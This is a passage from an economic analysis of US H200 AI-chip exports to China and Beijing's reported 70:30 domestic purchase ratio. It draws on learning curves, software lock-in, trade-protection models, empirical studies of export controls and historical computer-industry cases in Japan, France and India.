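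Forecasts from around the time of the H200 decision suggested that the real market matched the case in the example where imports displace nothing. CFR's McGuire and the Institute for Progress expected large shortages, and The Decoder's *Nvidia plans H200 production ramp at TSMC* reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026. CNAS put Chinese output that year at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Adding the American ceiling brings the total to about 1.28 million, well below the orders.

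Larger exports could change the result. If total Chinese demand were equivalent to two million H200s, imports would begin to displace domestic chips at about 1.6 million, roughly half of the three million in McGuire's scenario. His claim that those three million chips would only add computing power therefore requires demand equivalent to around 3.4 million H200s or more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, similarly argued that it mattered whether Washington sold a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The three million weaker Nvidia cards that Chinese firms have ordered could also meet some of the remaining demand, particularly for inference.

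### How officials count the 70:30 ratio

MLex reported a 70:30 ratio between Nvidia's products and domestic chips. If the ratio counts units, it would require about 171,000 domestic chips for the 400,000 H200s reported in The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent*. The ratio could also refer to value or computing power.

The Institute for Progress puts the H200's processing power about 32 per cent above that of Huawei's Ascend 910C, so a ratio based on computing power would require about 226,000 910Cs. The 910C may perform worse in use than its specifications suggest. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that it performs 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, which has about the same processing power as the H200. At that level of performance, firms would need about 286,000.

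If chips are counted by value, the result depends heavily on which Chinese chip the buyers choose. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) reported an expected price of about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 module, or 187,500 yuan a chip. At that price, the 400,000 chips would cost 75 billion yuan, and firms would have to spend a further 32 billion yuan on domestic chips. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026) reported that the newer Ascend 950PR would cost about 50,000 yuan, or 70,000 yuan with faster memory.

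| What officials count | Domestic chips required for 400,000 H200s |
|---|---|
| Units | 171,000 |
| Value, if firms buy the Ascend 910C | 195,000 |
| Computing power as advertised, Ascend 910C | 226,000 |
| Computing power in use, Ascend 910C | 286,000 |
| Value, Ascend 950PR with faster memory | 459,000 |
| Value, standard Ascend 950PR | 643,000 |

The figure for the 910C by value uses the Institute for Progress's estimate that the H200 offers 16 per cent more processing power for the same money. A ratio by value is easier to meet than one by computing power if firms buy the 910C, but much harder if they buy the cheaper 950PR. Firms would prefer whichever chip was more useful to them, and might choose an expensive one so that they could meet the spending requirement while installing fewer chips.

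The counting method also determines whether the ratio limits imports. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 950PR chips in 2026. If the ratio counts units, those shipments would allow imports of 1.75 million H200s, about twice Washington's ceiling. If it counts value at the standard price, they would allow only about 467,000, and Beijing's ratio would restrict imports more tightly than the American rule.

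A ratio by value also gives Huawei a reason to raise its price. The Information reported that the price of the 950PR rose 20 per cent within weeks as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed bulk orders. At 60,000 yuan a chip, firms could meet the ratio with about 536,000 chips instead of 643,000. Huawei would earn the same revenue from fewer chips, and its factory partner would gain less production experience.

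### Learning by doing

Lost sales can raise a chipmaker's costs for years because factories improve with practice. In semiconductors, this learning by doing mostly improves yield, the share of dies on each silicon wafer that work. Engineers run wafers through the process to find faults and adjust the machines, and each improvement spreads the cost of a wafer over more usable chips.

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), estimated the size of the effect from quarterly data on seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Unit costs fell by an average of 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubled. The usual formula for such a learning curve is

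*c* = *c*₀ × (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(log₂ 0.8),

where *Q* is everything a firm has made so far, *Q*₀ is what it had made at the start and *c*₀ is its unit cost then.

Suppose the Chinese industry in the invented example had made 100,000 chips before the year began. Selling 300,000 more would double its total twice, to 400,000, and cut unit cost to 64 per cent of its starting level. Selling 100,000 would double the total once and cut unit cost to 80 per cent. Imports of 900,000 would therefore make domestic chips 25 per cent more expensive to produce than with no imports or a 70:30 ratio. Cheaper chips would also win more orders the next year, so one bad year could become a lasting disadvantage.

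This penalty depends on how many chips the industry has already made. With 1,000,000 earlier chips, the same two sales figures would leave unit costs at 92 and 97 per cent of the starting level, a difference of only about 5 per cent. The right starting figure for Huawei is unclear. McGuire notes that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei, which gave Huawei experience in designing and selling them but gave SMIC no experience in manufacturing them.

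SMIC can also gain manufacturing experience from other products. The historian Chris Miller pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an August 2025 podcast, that SMIC still used much of its 7-nanometre production for smartphone chips. If imported H200s cut orders for Ascend dies, SMIC could fill the same machines with phone processors and keep gaining some of that experience. The lost sales would then do more damage to the parts of the industry that serve only AI chips, such as the packaging of dies with HBM.

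Two other findings by Irwin and Klenow weaken the argument that lost sales cause lasting harm. Experience with one generation of memory chip did little to reduce the cost of the next, so a firm that sold fewer chips in one generation could recover in a later one. Firms also learned from each other's production, though only about a third as much as from their own, and they learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Chinese factories probably learn less this way today because export controls block many of the contacts through which knowledge spreads. AI processors are also harder to design than memory chips, and their buyers care about software as well as price, so the 20 per cent rate is only a rough guide.

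### Lock-in

Unlike learning by doing, which happens in the factory, lock-in happens among customers. To move from CUDA to CANN, a firm must rewrite and test its code, retrain its engineers and accept delays. It will switch only if it expects the savings to exceed these costs. Supporters of H200 sales argue that every new project on Nvidia's chips makes leaving more expensive.

The cost of switching matters less to a large buyer because much of it is fixed. BNN Bloomberg reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia's chips in 2026. If moving its software cost a hypothetical 2 billion yuan, a 2 per cent saving on that budget would cover the cost in a year. A start-up that spends 50 million yuan a year could not justify even a small part of that cost. Lock-in is therefore strongest among small developers, who together write much of the shared code that makes CUDA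 attractive, and weakest among the large firms that buy the most chips.

CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) accepts that CUDA discourages customers from leaving Nvidia but argues that large AI companies can leave. The American developer Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia to other systems, including Amazon's Trainium chips, and Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips. CNAS argues that if these companies could leave without any government asking them to, Chinese laboratories under political pressure probably could too. The comparison understates the difficulty for a Chinese laboratory. Amazon and Google can have advanced chips made by TSMC, but a Chinese laboratory would have to accept a weaker chip as well as rewrite its code.

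Chinese firms can also make it easier to switch from Nvidia while still buying its chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that the big Chinese cloud companies were all buying Ascend chips as a hedge because they did not know when Washington would cut them off. Huawei made the 950PR more compatible with Nvidia's CUDA, so customers can move existing code to it with less work. This makes buyers less dependent on Nvidia, but developers who keep writing for CUDA will have less reason to improve Huawei's CANN.

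Domestic chips also carry a lock-in risk. Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models, as Brookings points out in its June commentary, so these firms would prefer not to depend on it. Some are designing their own chips. A rule that reserves demand for Chinese chips in general would help those efforts, but one that in practice favours Huawei would strengthen a competitor.

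The end of legal H200 shipments works against the White House's plan. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), estimated that Nvidia chips already in China could sustain current operations for six to 12 months. He expected developers to adapt their software to domestic chips in the meantime, starting with inference, where Chinese chips can already handle many tasks. Training would be harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Global Times is a state-run newspaper with an interest in making Chinese substitution look likely, but American analysts agree with Chen about where it would be difficult.

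### Models of local content, infant industries and coercion

Economists have studied each part of this problem formally, though for industries in general. Gene Grossman's *The Theory of Domestic Content Protection and Content Preference* (1981) examines rules that make manufacturers use a minimum share of domestic parts. Such a rule acts like a tax on foreign parts that pays for a subsidy on domestic ones, because the manufacturer pays a blend of the two prices. If the domestic part is more expensive, a higher required share raises the blended price, so the manufacturer produces less and buys fewer parts in total, though a larger share of them come from the domestic supplier.

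An invented example shows how the rule can fail. Suppose a unit of computing costs 100 on foreign chips and 300 on domestic ones, including the costs of lower reliability and software work, and that firms would buy 1,000 units at a price of 100, with demand falling with the square of the price. With a 30 per cent domestic share, the average price is 160 and domestic chipmakers sell 117 units. At 50 per cent they sell 125, but at 100 per cent they sell only 111, because the price has tripled and buyers have cut their purchases by almost 90 per cent.

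The effect of a domestic-content rule depends on how easily buyers can do without chips. ByteDance and Alibaba are competing to build AI models and may keep buying at almost any price, so raising the required domestic share would keep increasing domestic sales. A university or small start-up may stop buying. Firms can also avoid the rule if they can rent foreign chips abroad, which makes demand in China more sensitive to price. The effect also depends on competition among domestic suppliers. If one dominates, the rule leaves buyers with little choice but to buy from it, and it may raise its price instead of its output.

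Marc Melitz, in *When and How Should Infant Industries Be Protected?* (2005), asks when a government should accept higher prices now so that a young industry can learn. In his model, firms do not capture all the benefits of their learning, so they produce too little without help. Protection is worthwhile only if the industry has enough left to learn, and learns fast enough, for the gains to exceed the cost to users. That cost is lower when domestic and foreign goods are close substitutes. This supports Beijing's reported approach of reserving inference for Chinese chips while admitting Nvidia's for training, where the domestic substitutes are poorer.

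Melitz also finds that an import quota is better than a tariff if the government cannot easily adjust its policy over time. A fixed tariff keeps raising the price of imports after the domestic industry has caught up, whereas a fixed quota restricts imports less as domestic costs fall and buyers want fewer foreign goods. A purchase ratio lacks this advantage. If demand rose from 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 chips, a quota of 700,000 would leave up to 800,000 sales for domestic firms, but a 70:30 ratio of foreign to domestic chips would guarantee them only 450,000.

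Two of Melitz's assumptions fit Chinese AI chips imperfectly. He assumes that much of the learning benefits rivals, but Irwin and Klenow found that firms learn most from their own output. A company that keeps most of the gains has a reason to accept early losses without protection, if it can borrow enough to survive them. Melitz also assumes that a protected industry can expand. If export controls on tools and HBM fix the number of chips that Chinese factories can make, protection raises prices without adding production or experience.

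*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, considers the risk that a foreign supplier cuts off the importer for political reasons, which Grossman and Melitz do not. In its model, a dominant country can threaten to end a trading relationship, and the threat is powerful when other suppliers are poor substitutes. Large economies of scale strengthen the threat, because everyone gains by using the dominant supplier and alternatives stay small. Importing countries therefore accept some loss of efficiency to build alternatives. Each may gain from this, but when many do it, they split world markets and leave everyone worse off than a coordinated policy would.

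This helps explain why the White House's plan to keep Chinese firms dependent could fail. The more leverage Washington expects to gain from H200 sales, the more reason Beijing has to limit them, and Washington showed it was willing to use such leverage when it suddenly restricted H20 sales in April 2025. A promise of lasting access would weaken Beijing's motive, but American officials would have to give up the option to restrict sales, which makes the dependence useful to them.

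The model also provides a reason for a purchase ratio that does not depend on learning. A dominant supplier's power grows disproportionately as its share of supply approaches 100 per cent, so the first alternatives reduce it most. A 30 per cent domestic share could therefore give Beijing much of the security of complete self-reliance while giving up less computing power. This holds only if the domestic supply would survive a cut-off of American chips. That is doubtful because SMIC uses foreign machines and Huawei uses foreign memory, which Washington and its allies could restrict at the same time.

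## Statistical studies of technology conditions and technology denial

Economists have studied how access conditions and loss of access affect a domestic industry. One group of studies covers cases in which China let foreign companies into its market in return for technology, and measures what the conditions added to ordinary access. A second group covers countries that a war or an export control cut off from foreign goods, and compares denial with ordinary trade. None of these studies compares conditional access with denial, which is the comparison that matters for a decision on H200 licences.

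Most of the studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers take a group of firms that a policy affected (*A*) and a similar group that it did not (*B*), and subtract the second group's change from the first's:

effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before).

If affected firms went from 10 patents a year to 16 while unaffected firms went from 10 to 13, the estimated effect is three patents a year. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

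### Market access in exchange for technology

Economists call China's policy of exchanging market access for technology "quid pro quo". Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, estimated its effect with a model of several countries' economies, using evidence from Chinese patents to support their assumptions about the terms of the deals. The model matched the data much better once it included the policy. It implied large welfare gains for China and losses for the countries whose companies invested there. These gains are measured against a simulated economy, so they depend on the assumed terms. They are also national totals, which could be large even if some Chinese industries never caught up.

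The car industry offers a more direct test, because foreign carmakers had to form joint ventures with Chinese companies to enter the market. Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, studied the cars that the Chinese partners sold under their own brands. For example, if a foreign partner makes good engines but poor seats, and its Chinese partner's own cars show the same pattern while other Chinese cars do not, knowledge has probably passed between the two. Comparing strengths and weaknesses within the same car controls for anything that improves the whole car, such as a bigger budget.

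Bai and colleagues found this pattern, and traced it partly to workers changing jobs and to shared suppliers. But the ownership ties explained only 8.3 per cent of the quality improvement in the partners' cars between 2001 and 2014. In a 2023 version of the paper, they estimated that the joint venture rule raised the quality of these cars by 3.8 to 12.7 per cent and their sales by 0.9 to 3.9 per cent, compared with letting foreign carmakers invest freely. The method misses knowledge that spread to every Chinese carmaker, so the full effect of foreign investment was probably larger, although some of that wider learning would have happened without the rule.

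A broader study by Jiang, Keller and colleagues, *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers*, covers joint ventures in all industries. It found that foreign investors picked Chinese partners that were already larger, more productive and more innovative than other firms. In an earlier version, which used data on every international joint venture in China from 1998 to 2007, Keller, Ridley and colleagues found that the partners were also more likely to have subsidies. Because of these advantages, a simple comparison with other firms would overstate the benefits of joint ventures. After allowing for them, the economists still found gains in productivity and technology, both for the partners and for other Chinese firms.

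Jiang and colleagues found that spillovers to other firms in the same industry grew after China joined the WTO in 2001 and eased its joint venture requirements. They suggest that WTO rules made China's commitments more credible, which raised the gains from foreign technology. If so, a weaker condition produced more learning than a stronger one. However, joining the WTO also cut tariffs and increased competition, and either change could have led Chinese firms to learn faster.

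Of these cases, high-speed rail is the closest to a deliberate purchase with technology attached. From 2004 China's railway ministry bought trains from Kawasaki, Siemens, Alstom and Bombardier on terms that included transferring technology to Chinese manufacturers. Lin, Qin and Xie (2021), in *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?*, used variation in which technologies the project covered and which cities had railway firms that benefited. They found significant spillovers to other firms near the recipients. But the recipients were in cities that already had railway industries, and the state was spending heavily on new lines, so some of the extra innovation may have come from the orders rather than the foreign technology.

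These results don't apply well to the H200. The foreign companies in these studies shared technology with Chinese partners, so engineers could change employers and suppliers could learn a foreign customer's standards. A Chinese firm that buys an H200 gets only a finished chip. The reported 70:30 ratio would reserve sales for domestic chipmakers, and none of these studies estimates the effect of doing that.

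### French cotton behind the Napoleonic blockade

Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied a case in which trade protection came and went for reasons unrelated to the industry it protected. The Napoleonic Wars, from 1803 to 1815, disrupted trade with Britain and changed the routes by which British goods reached the French Empire, making them much harder to get in some regions than in others. The regions that gained more protection added more mechanised cotton spinning, and still had more of it long after the wars. They also had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

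This study of the blockade is the best evidence in either group that a temporary loss of imports can build an industry, because French officials did not choose which regions to protect. Its main limit here is that the blockade protected French spinners from British yarn while they could still get spinning machines. Chinese chipmakers have some protection from Nvidia but cannot buy the best lithography machines.

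Juhász cautioned against using her result to argue for protection today (American Economic Association, 2017). Multinational companies can now easily move technology and people between countries, so a country may reach the frontier faster without protection. She added that "infant-industry arguments really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". Chinese chipmakers are behind the frontier, and export controls restrict the movement of technology that would help them catch up, so her caution applies less to them than to most modern industries.

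### The American rule of 2007

The most careful study of an American export control, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a rule that took effect in 2007 and restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the Bureau of Industry and Security removed 18 after public comments. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only goods in the removed categories.

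The value of affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other countries did not replace the lost supply. The affected firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent, while their sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

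The effect on domestic suppliers of the controlled goods matters more for Huawei and China's toolmakers. These suppliers' patent applications in related technologies rose by 361 per cent, but from a low base. Only about 2 per cent of them applied for such a patent in a typical year before 2007, and the rule raised that share by 4.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, the first year available. Firms that had learned to replace the imports after 2007 were more likely to have customers in 2014 than those that had tried and failed, so the sample may overrepresent successful firms.

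The comparison group may also be a problem. Officials chose which goods to control partly by their military importance, so Beijing might have supported those goods even without the controls. However, the two groups of firms had similar innovation trends before 2007, and private firms account for most of the response. Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways of building the comparison. In one, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. In the other, which used a much smaller sample, several other results weakened. The rise in patents related to the controlled goods held in both. It remains unclear whether the new patents made firms more productive.

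### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, that American suppliers may not sell controlled goods to without a licence, which the US government usually refuses. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from the American research organisation MITRE, examined the accounts of Chinese firms on the list. Over the five years after listing, their revenue was on average 58 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, their employment 33 per cent lower and their total assets 36 per cent lower. Revenue fell fastest in electronics and computing. The firms' solvency did not change significantly.

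These averages come from 149 firms, out of 1,227 Chinese names on the list, because the method needs at least three years of accounts after listing. Firms that closed or stopped publishing accounts are missing, so the damage could be greater, and the solvency finding is weak evidence about the risk of bankruptcy. The damage could also be smaller, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether firms moved business into new, unlisted companies, which would look like lost revenue.

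Studies of innovation at these firms contradict each other. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, found that listing reduced the number and quality of a firm's patents. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in research spending. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports increases in patents and research spending. Albertson and colleagues list four other papers that found gains in innovation.

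| Study | Firms and years | Comparison group | Result of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 firms on the list, 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries, weighted to be similar | Revenue down 58 per cent, jobs down 33 per cent |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 firms on the list, 2006–2021 | Firms with similar characteristics and patents | Fewer and less-cited patents |
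| Hayakawa and Yang | Firm data, 2015–2022 | Matched firms | No rise in research spending or intensity |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Companies on mainland stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | Companies not on the list, or not yet | More patents and research spending |

The studies may disagree partly because they include different firms. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. A sample with few such firms would show no decline. Companies listed on China's stock exchanges can also raise money more easily than most, which would help them spend more on research after a shock. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by running the different methods on the same firms.

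### Suppliers gain and customers lose

The results are more consistent on how sanctions affect firms linked to the targets. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, summarise a study that used American and Chinese patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated in each field. Sanctions hurt the targeted Chinese firms and those that depended on their technology, while upstream firms became more productive and produced more original inventions. Cao and colleagues found the same split in patents, although the upstream rise was modest. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a research poster, reports that Chinese suppliers' share prices rose by 3.48 per cent after sanctions on their customers, while American suppliers' share prices fell by 2.93 per cent.

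American companies did not replace the business they lost. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, estimated that affected US suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value, an average of $857 million each. The targeted Chinese firms formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and non-American companies that already supplied them earned more. The $130 billion reflects the profits investors expected the US suppliers to lose. The new supply links are firmer evidence that Chinese buyers turned to domestic firms when they had to.

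On this evidence, denying the H200 to ByteDance should hurt ByteDance and help Huawei, and denying American tools to SMIC should help Naura, as Naura's experience since 2023 suggests it did. That supports the view that access to foreign chips slows domestic chipmakers. However, Han and colleagues found that in fields where American and Chinese technologies had separated, Chinese firms patented more but earned less profit, which the researchers call "reinventing the wheel". Their measure cannot fully separate the effects of American policy from those of Chinese policy, because heavy subsidies in a field could also bring in new firms, raise patenting and reduce profits without any American action.

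### Studies of the chip controls since 2022

There is less evidence on the recent chip controls, and most of it concerns trade. In *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found in monthly trade data that American chip exports fell significantly after the controls, while exports of chipmaking tools from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose significantly. The paper measures short-term effects, and Chinese factories had good reason to stockpile tools before the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls. Some of the increase was therefore probably temporary, but the stockpiled machines are still in use.

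A study of software illustrates how hard it is to isolate the effect of the controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often developers copied AI code projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four American policy decisions between August 2022 and December 2024, and compares projects related to language models with other projects. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released its best-known models within two months of the December 2024 ones. Both would have drawn developers to language models regardless of American policy. The regional figures also rely on guesses about developers' locations based on the time of day.

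These studies do not estimate how the controls affected the number or quality of Chinese AI chips. Too few firms make the chips for the usual statistical methods to work.

### Why patent counts can mislead

Most of the evidence that denial encourages innovation relies on patent data, which is a poor measure of progress in chipmaking. Much of SMIC's progress consists of raising yield, and companies usually keep such improvements secret. A factory could therefore double the number of working dies it makes without filing a patent, and a rise in patent filings doesn't necessarily mean that yield has improved.

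The results also depend on which patents researchers count. Liu and colleagues included utility models, Chinese patents that have to meet a lower standard, but found that granted invention patents rose too. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents and adjusted for how often later patents cited them. Local governments in China also paid firms to file patents for many years, so a firm under political pressure to innovate could respond by filing more patents at little expense.

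Where a company files patents depends partly on where it hopes to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields, compared with other fields. An American company that can no longer sell a product in China has less reason to protect it there, even if its research is going well. For the same reason, a drop in a sanctioned Chinese firm's foreign patents may mean only that it has lost foreign customers. Foreign filings are also a narrow sample, since patents with counterparts abroad make up only 1 per cent of those at China's patent office, according to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026).

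Citations help separate important patents from trivial ones, but they take time to build up. Cao and colleagues counted the citations each patent received in the three years after publication. Patent offices typically publish applications about 18 months after filing, so the count for patents filed just after the October 2022 controls will not be complete until 2027.

### Washington does not choose firms at random

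The United States restricts firms because they are important, growing or close to the military, and these traits also affect how the firms would have performed without restrictions. In Albertson and colleagues' sample, the listed firms had about five times the average revenue of the unlisted firms before listing. Weighting the unlisted firms to resemble the listed ones removed most of this gap, but it could not remove differences that do not appear in company accounts, such as a promise of state support.

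State support makes the results especially hard to interpret. If Beijing gives a firm subsidies and government orders because Washington has restricted it, the estimate combines the harm from the restriction with the benefit of the support. A study could find no effect even if both were large. The combined estimate may still be useful to American officials, who have to expect a Chinese response, but it would overstate how much denial helps an industry in a country that could not afford similar support.

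### From an average industry to AI chips

The average effect across many industries can differ in direction from the effect in one of them. Suppose exporters cut off 20 industries. In 18 of them, local suppliers can still buy the tools they need, and their output rises by 40 per cent. In the other two, exporters block the tools as well, and output falls by 10 per cent. The average is a rise of 35 per cent, which is close to the result in the 18 industries but hides the fall in the other two.

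Chinese AI chips look more like the other two. Huawei and SMIC gain customers when Washington blocks Nvidia's chips, as suppliers do in these studies, but they are also targets that have lost foreign inputs. The studies find gains for suppliers and losses for targets, and they cannot show which is larger for a firm that is both. The 2007 study also had 1,321 affected suppliers, so one firm's failure hardly mattered, whereas one manufacturing problem at SMIC could hold back most of China's advanced AI chip output.

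### Capable local firms and competing foreign sellers

The two groups of studies partly support the idea that access conditions work best when domestic firms can absorb foreign technology. Neither group tests whether the conditions work best when several foreign companies compete for the country's market.

The clearest evidence on how a firm's existing capability affects its response comes from studies of technology denial. Cao and colleagues found that firms with more patents before listing lost fewer afterwards, as did firms in fields where China was technologically closer to the United States. Liu and colleagues found a larger patent response among firms that had patented before. However, firms with no earlier research spending increased their innovation about as much as the others. In the joint venture studies, foreign companies chose the more capable partners, but this does not establish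 that those partners learned more than weaker firms would have.

Several foreign companies competed for Chinese business in cars and high-speed rail, and both industries show spillovers. But no study compares them with an industry that had a single foreign seller, so the competition may have made little difference. When one country denies a technology, rival sellers elsewhere can help the importer only if their own governments allow it. European and Japanese toolmakers sold more to China after the first American chip controls, but other countries' exporters did not replace the goods restricted in 2007.

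With the H200, Beijing could use competition between Nvidia and AMD to seek a lower price, but neither company can give a Chinese partner an advanced chip design without American permission.

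## Case histories of computers and semiconductors

In 1960 Japan obtained a licence to use IBM's patents, something Beijing cannot get from Nvidia. The American government, an ally of Japan, did not block the deal. In later decades it blocked exports of certain computers and chips to buyers in France, India and China, and all three countries then tried to make their own.

| Case | What the foreign side withheld | What it allowed | What the importer demanded | What local industry made | How competitive it was |
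|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1956–1979 | IBM's patents, until 1960 | Production in Japan by IBM and Texas Instruments | Patent licences and limits on output | Mainframe computers and memory chips | Fujitsu outsold IBM in Japan by 1979 |
| France, 1964–1976 | The largest American computers, for weapons work | Ordinary American computers | Nothing from the sellers | CII's Iris computers | Sold mainly to the state |
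| India, 1987–1998 | A Cray for a science institute | A smaller Cray for weather forecasting | Nothing from the sellers | PARAM parallel computers | Useful for research, few sales |
| Chinese supercomputers, 2015–2018 | Intel chips for four institutions | Most chips for other buyers | Nothing from the sellers | Sunway and Matrix processors | World's fastest computer, few commercial sales |
| Huawei, since 2019 | Advanced chips and manufacturing | 4G phone chips until 2024 | Nothing from the sellers | Kirin phone chips made by SMIC | Two to three years behind in 2023, but popular in China |

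Only Japan demanded anything from the foreign sellers. The other four cases are evidence about partial denial, and they don't show whether access conditions work. A local product appeared in all four, and historians have written much less about industries that failed to respond to a refusal.

### Japan's terms for IBM and Texas Instruments

IBM wholly owned its Japanese subsidiary and would not license its basic computer patents to Japanese manufacturers. In 1956 the subsidiary planned an agreement with its parent that would let it send royalties abroad, which required government approval. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM*, a history by Japan's computing society, officials would not approve the agreement without conditions. The dispute lasted until the end of October 1960, when the Ministry of International Trade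 and Industry (MITI) accepted IBM's counterproposal in full.

IBM licensed its patents to Japanese firms for a royalty of about 5 per cent, and MITI gained a say in how many computers IBM made in Japan. The museum's account suggests that the final terms were largely IBM's, although people usually describe the deal as a victory for MITI. IBM also kept full ownership of its Japanese subsidiary, at a time when Japan allowed very few foreign manufacturers to do so.

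The patents gave Japanese firms the right to use IBM's inventions, but the firms still lacked software and peripherals such as printers and disk drives. *Sperry Rand's Progress in the Japanese Computer Market and Negotiations with Toshiba* (Aoki, 2018) describes how they had to negotiate with American companies for these. IBM would not share its designs, but its smaller rivals were willing. Hitachi made an agreement with RCA, NEC with Honeywell and Toshiba with General Electric. Competition among foreign sellers clearly improved Japan's terms, an effect that the statistical studies could not test.

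MITI also controlled computer imports and pressed companies that applied for a foreign machine to take a Japanese one instead. Chinese officials similarly asked firms in July 2026 to explain why they needed an H200.

Japanese computer makers also had a financial problem, because customers rented computers instead of buying them and manufacturers had to wait years to recover the cost of each machine. In 1961 the manufacturers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company, which used cheap loans from a state bank to buy their computers and rent them to users. This gave the manufacturers a guaranteed market. They also had a reason to improve their computers, because they had to buy back the machines that customers returned and lost money if a model became obsolete quickly.

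Texas Instruments applied in 1964 to open a wholly owned chip factory in Japan. Approval took until 1968 and required the company to accept a joint venture with Sony, license its integrated circuit patents to Japanese chipmakers and limit its output for the first few years. It bought out Sony's share in 1972.

Japanese makers had about half of their home computer market by the mid-1960s, mostly in smaller machines. IBM held close to 75 per cent of the market for large business computers for most of that decade, according to *The Japanese Conspiracy* (1989), a House of Representatives speech that quotes a polemical book by Marvin Wolf. After IBM introduced a new generation of computers in 1970, MITI paired up the six main Japanese manufacturers and subsidised their research. Japan lifted its restrictions on computer imports in the mid-1970s, and Fujitsu passed IBM in Japanese sales in 1979.

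It is hard to say how much of this the conditions on IBM achieved. Fujitsu, the most successful Japanese maker, was the only large one without an American partner in the 1960s, although it later invested in a company founded by Gene Amdahl, a former IBM designer. The patent licences let all the firms compete without fear of lawsuits, and the rental company gave them cash and customers. Beijing can copy the support for customers, but not the licences.

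Japan's success in chips led the United States to demand a purchase ratio in favour of the exporter. In 1986 Japan agreed that foreign companies should have 20 per cent of its chip market. Japanese chipmakers led the world market from 1986 to 1992, according to the ITIF report *Backfire* (Balbontin, 2025).

### France's Plan Calcul

In the mid-1960s the US government refused to let France's atomic energy commission buy the largest American computers, such as Control Data's 6600, because it opposed French work on nuclear weapons. French officials were already alarmed that General Electric had bought into Machines Bull, the country's leading computer maker, in 1964. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. The government merged several firms into a new company, CII, and gave it subsidies and public contracts.

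The American refusal covered weapons work, so French companies could still buy ordinary American computers, many of which IBM made in France. CII therefore had a protected market in the public sector and strong competition everywhere else. Its first large computer was an American design made under licence from Scientific Data Systems. It then sold its own Iris computers, but mainly to state bodies. In 1975 the government gave up on independence and agreed to merge CII with Bull, which by then belonged to the American company Honeywell.

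The refusal did not stop the weapons work either. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

France and Japan both subsidised their computer industries and steered public buyers towards local machines. Japan also restricted private purchases of foreign machines, and six Japanese manufacturers competed for the protected sales, while France relied mainly on one. China today has many AI chip designers, as Japan had many computer makers, but it relies on a single manufacturer for most of its advanced chips.

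### India's Cray and the PARAM machines

India asked to buy American supercomputers in the 1980s. The United States approved a one-processor Cray X-MP for a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi, under safeguards meant to keep weapons scientists from using it, but refused to sell a more powerful Cray to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore.

The Indian government then founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a substitute. In 1991 C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 8000, which divided each calculation among many small processors. The largest version could in theory perform about a billion operations a second, several times as many as the Cray in New Delhi. But programs written for the Cray relied on one very fast processor, so scientists had to rewrite them before they would run well on the PARAM.

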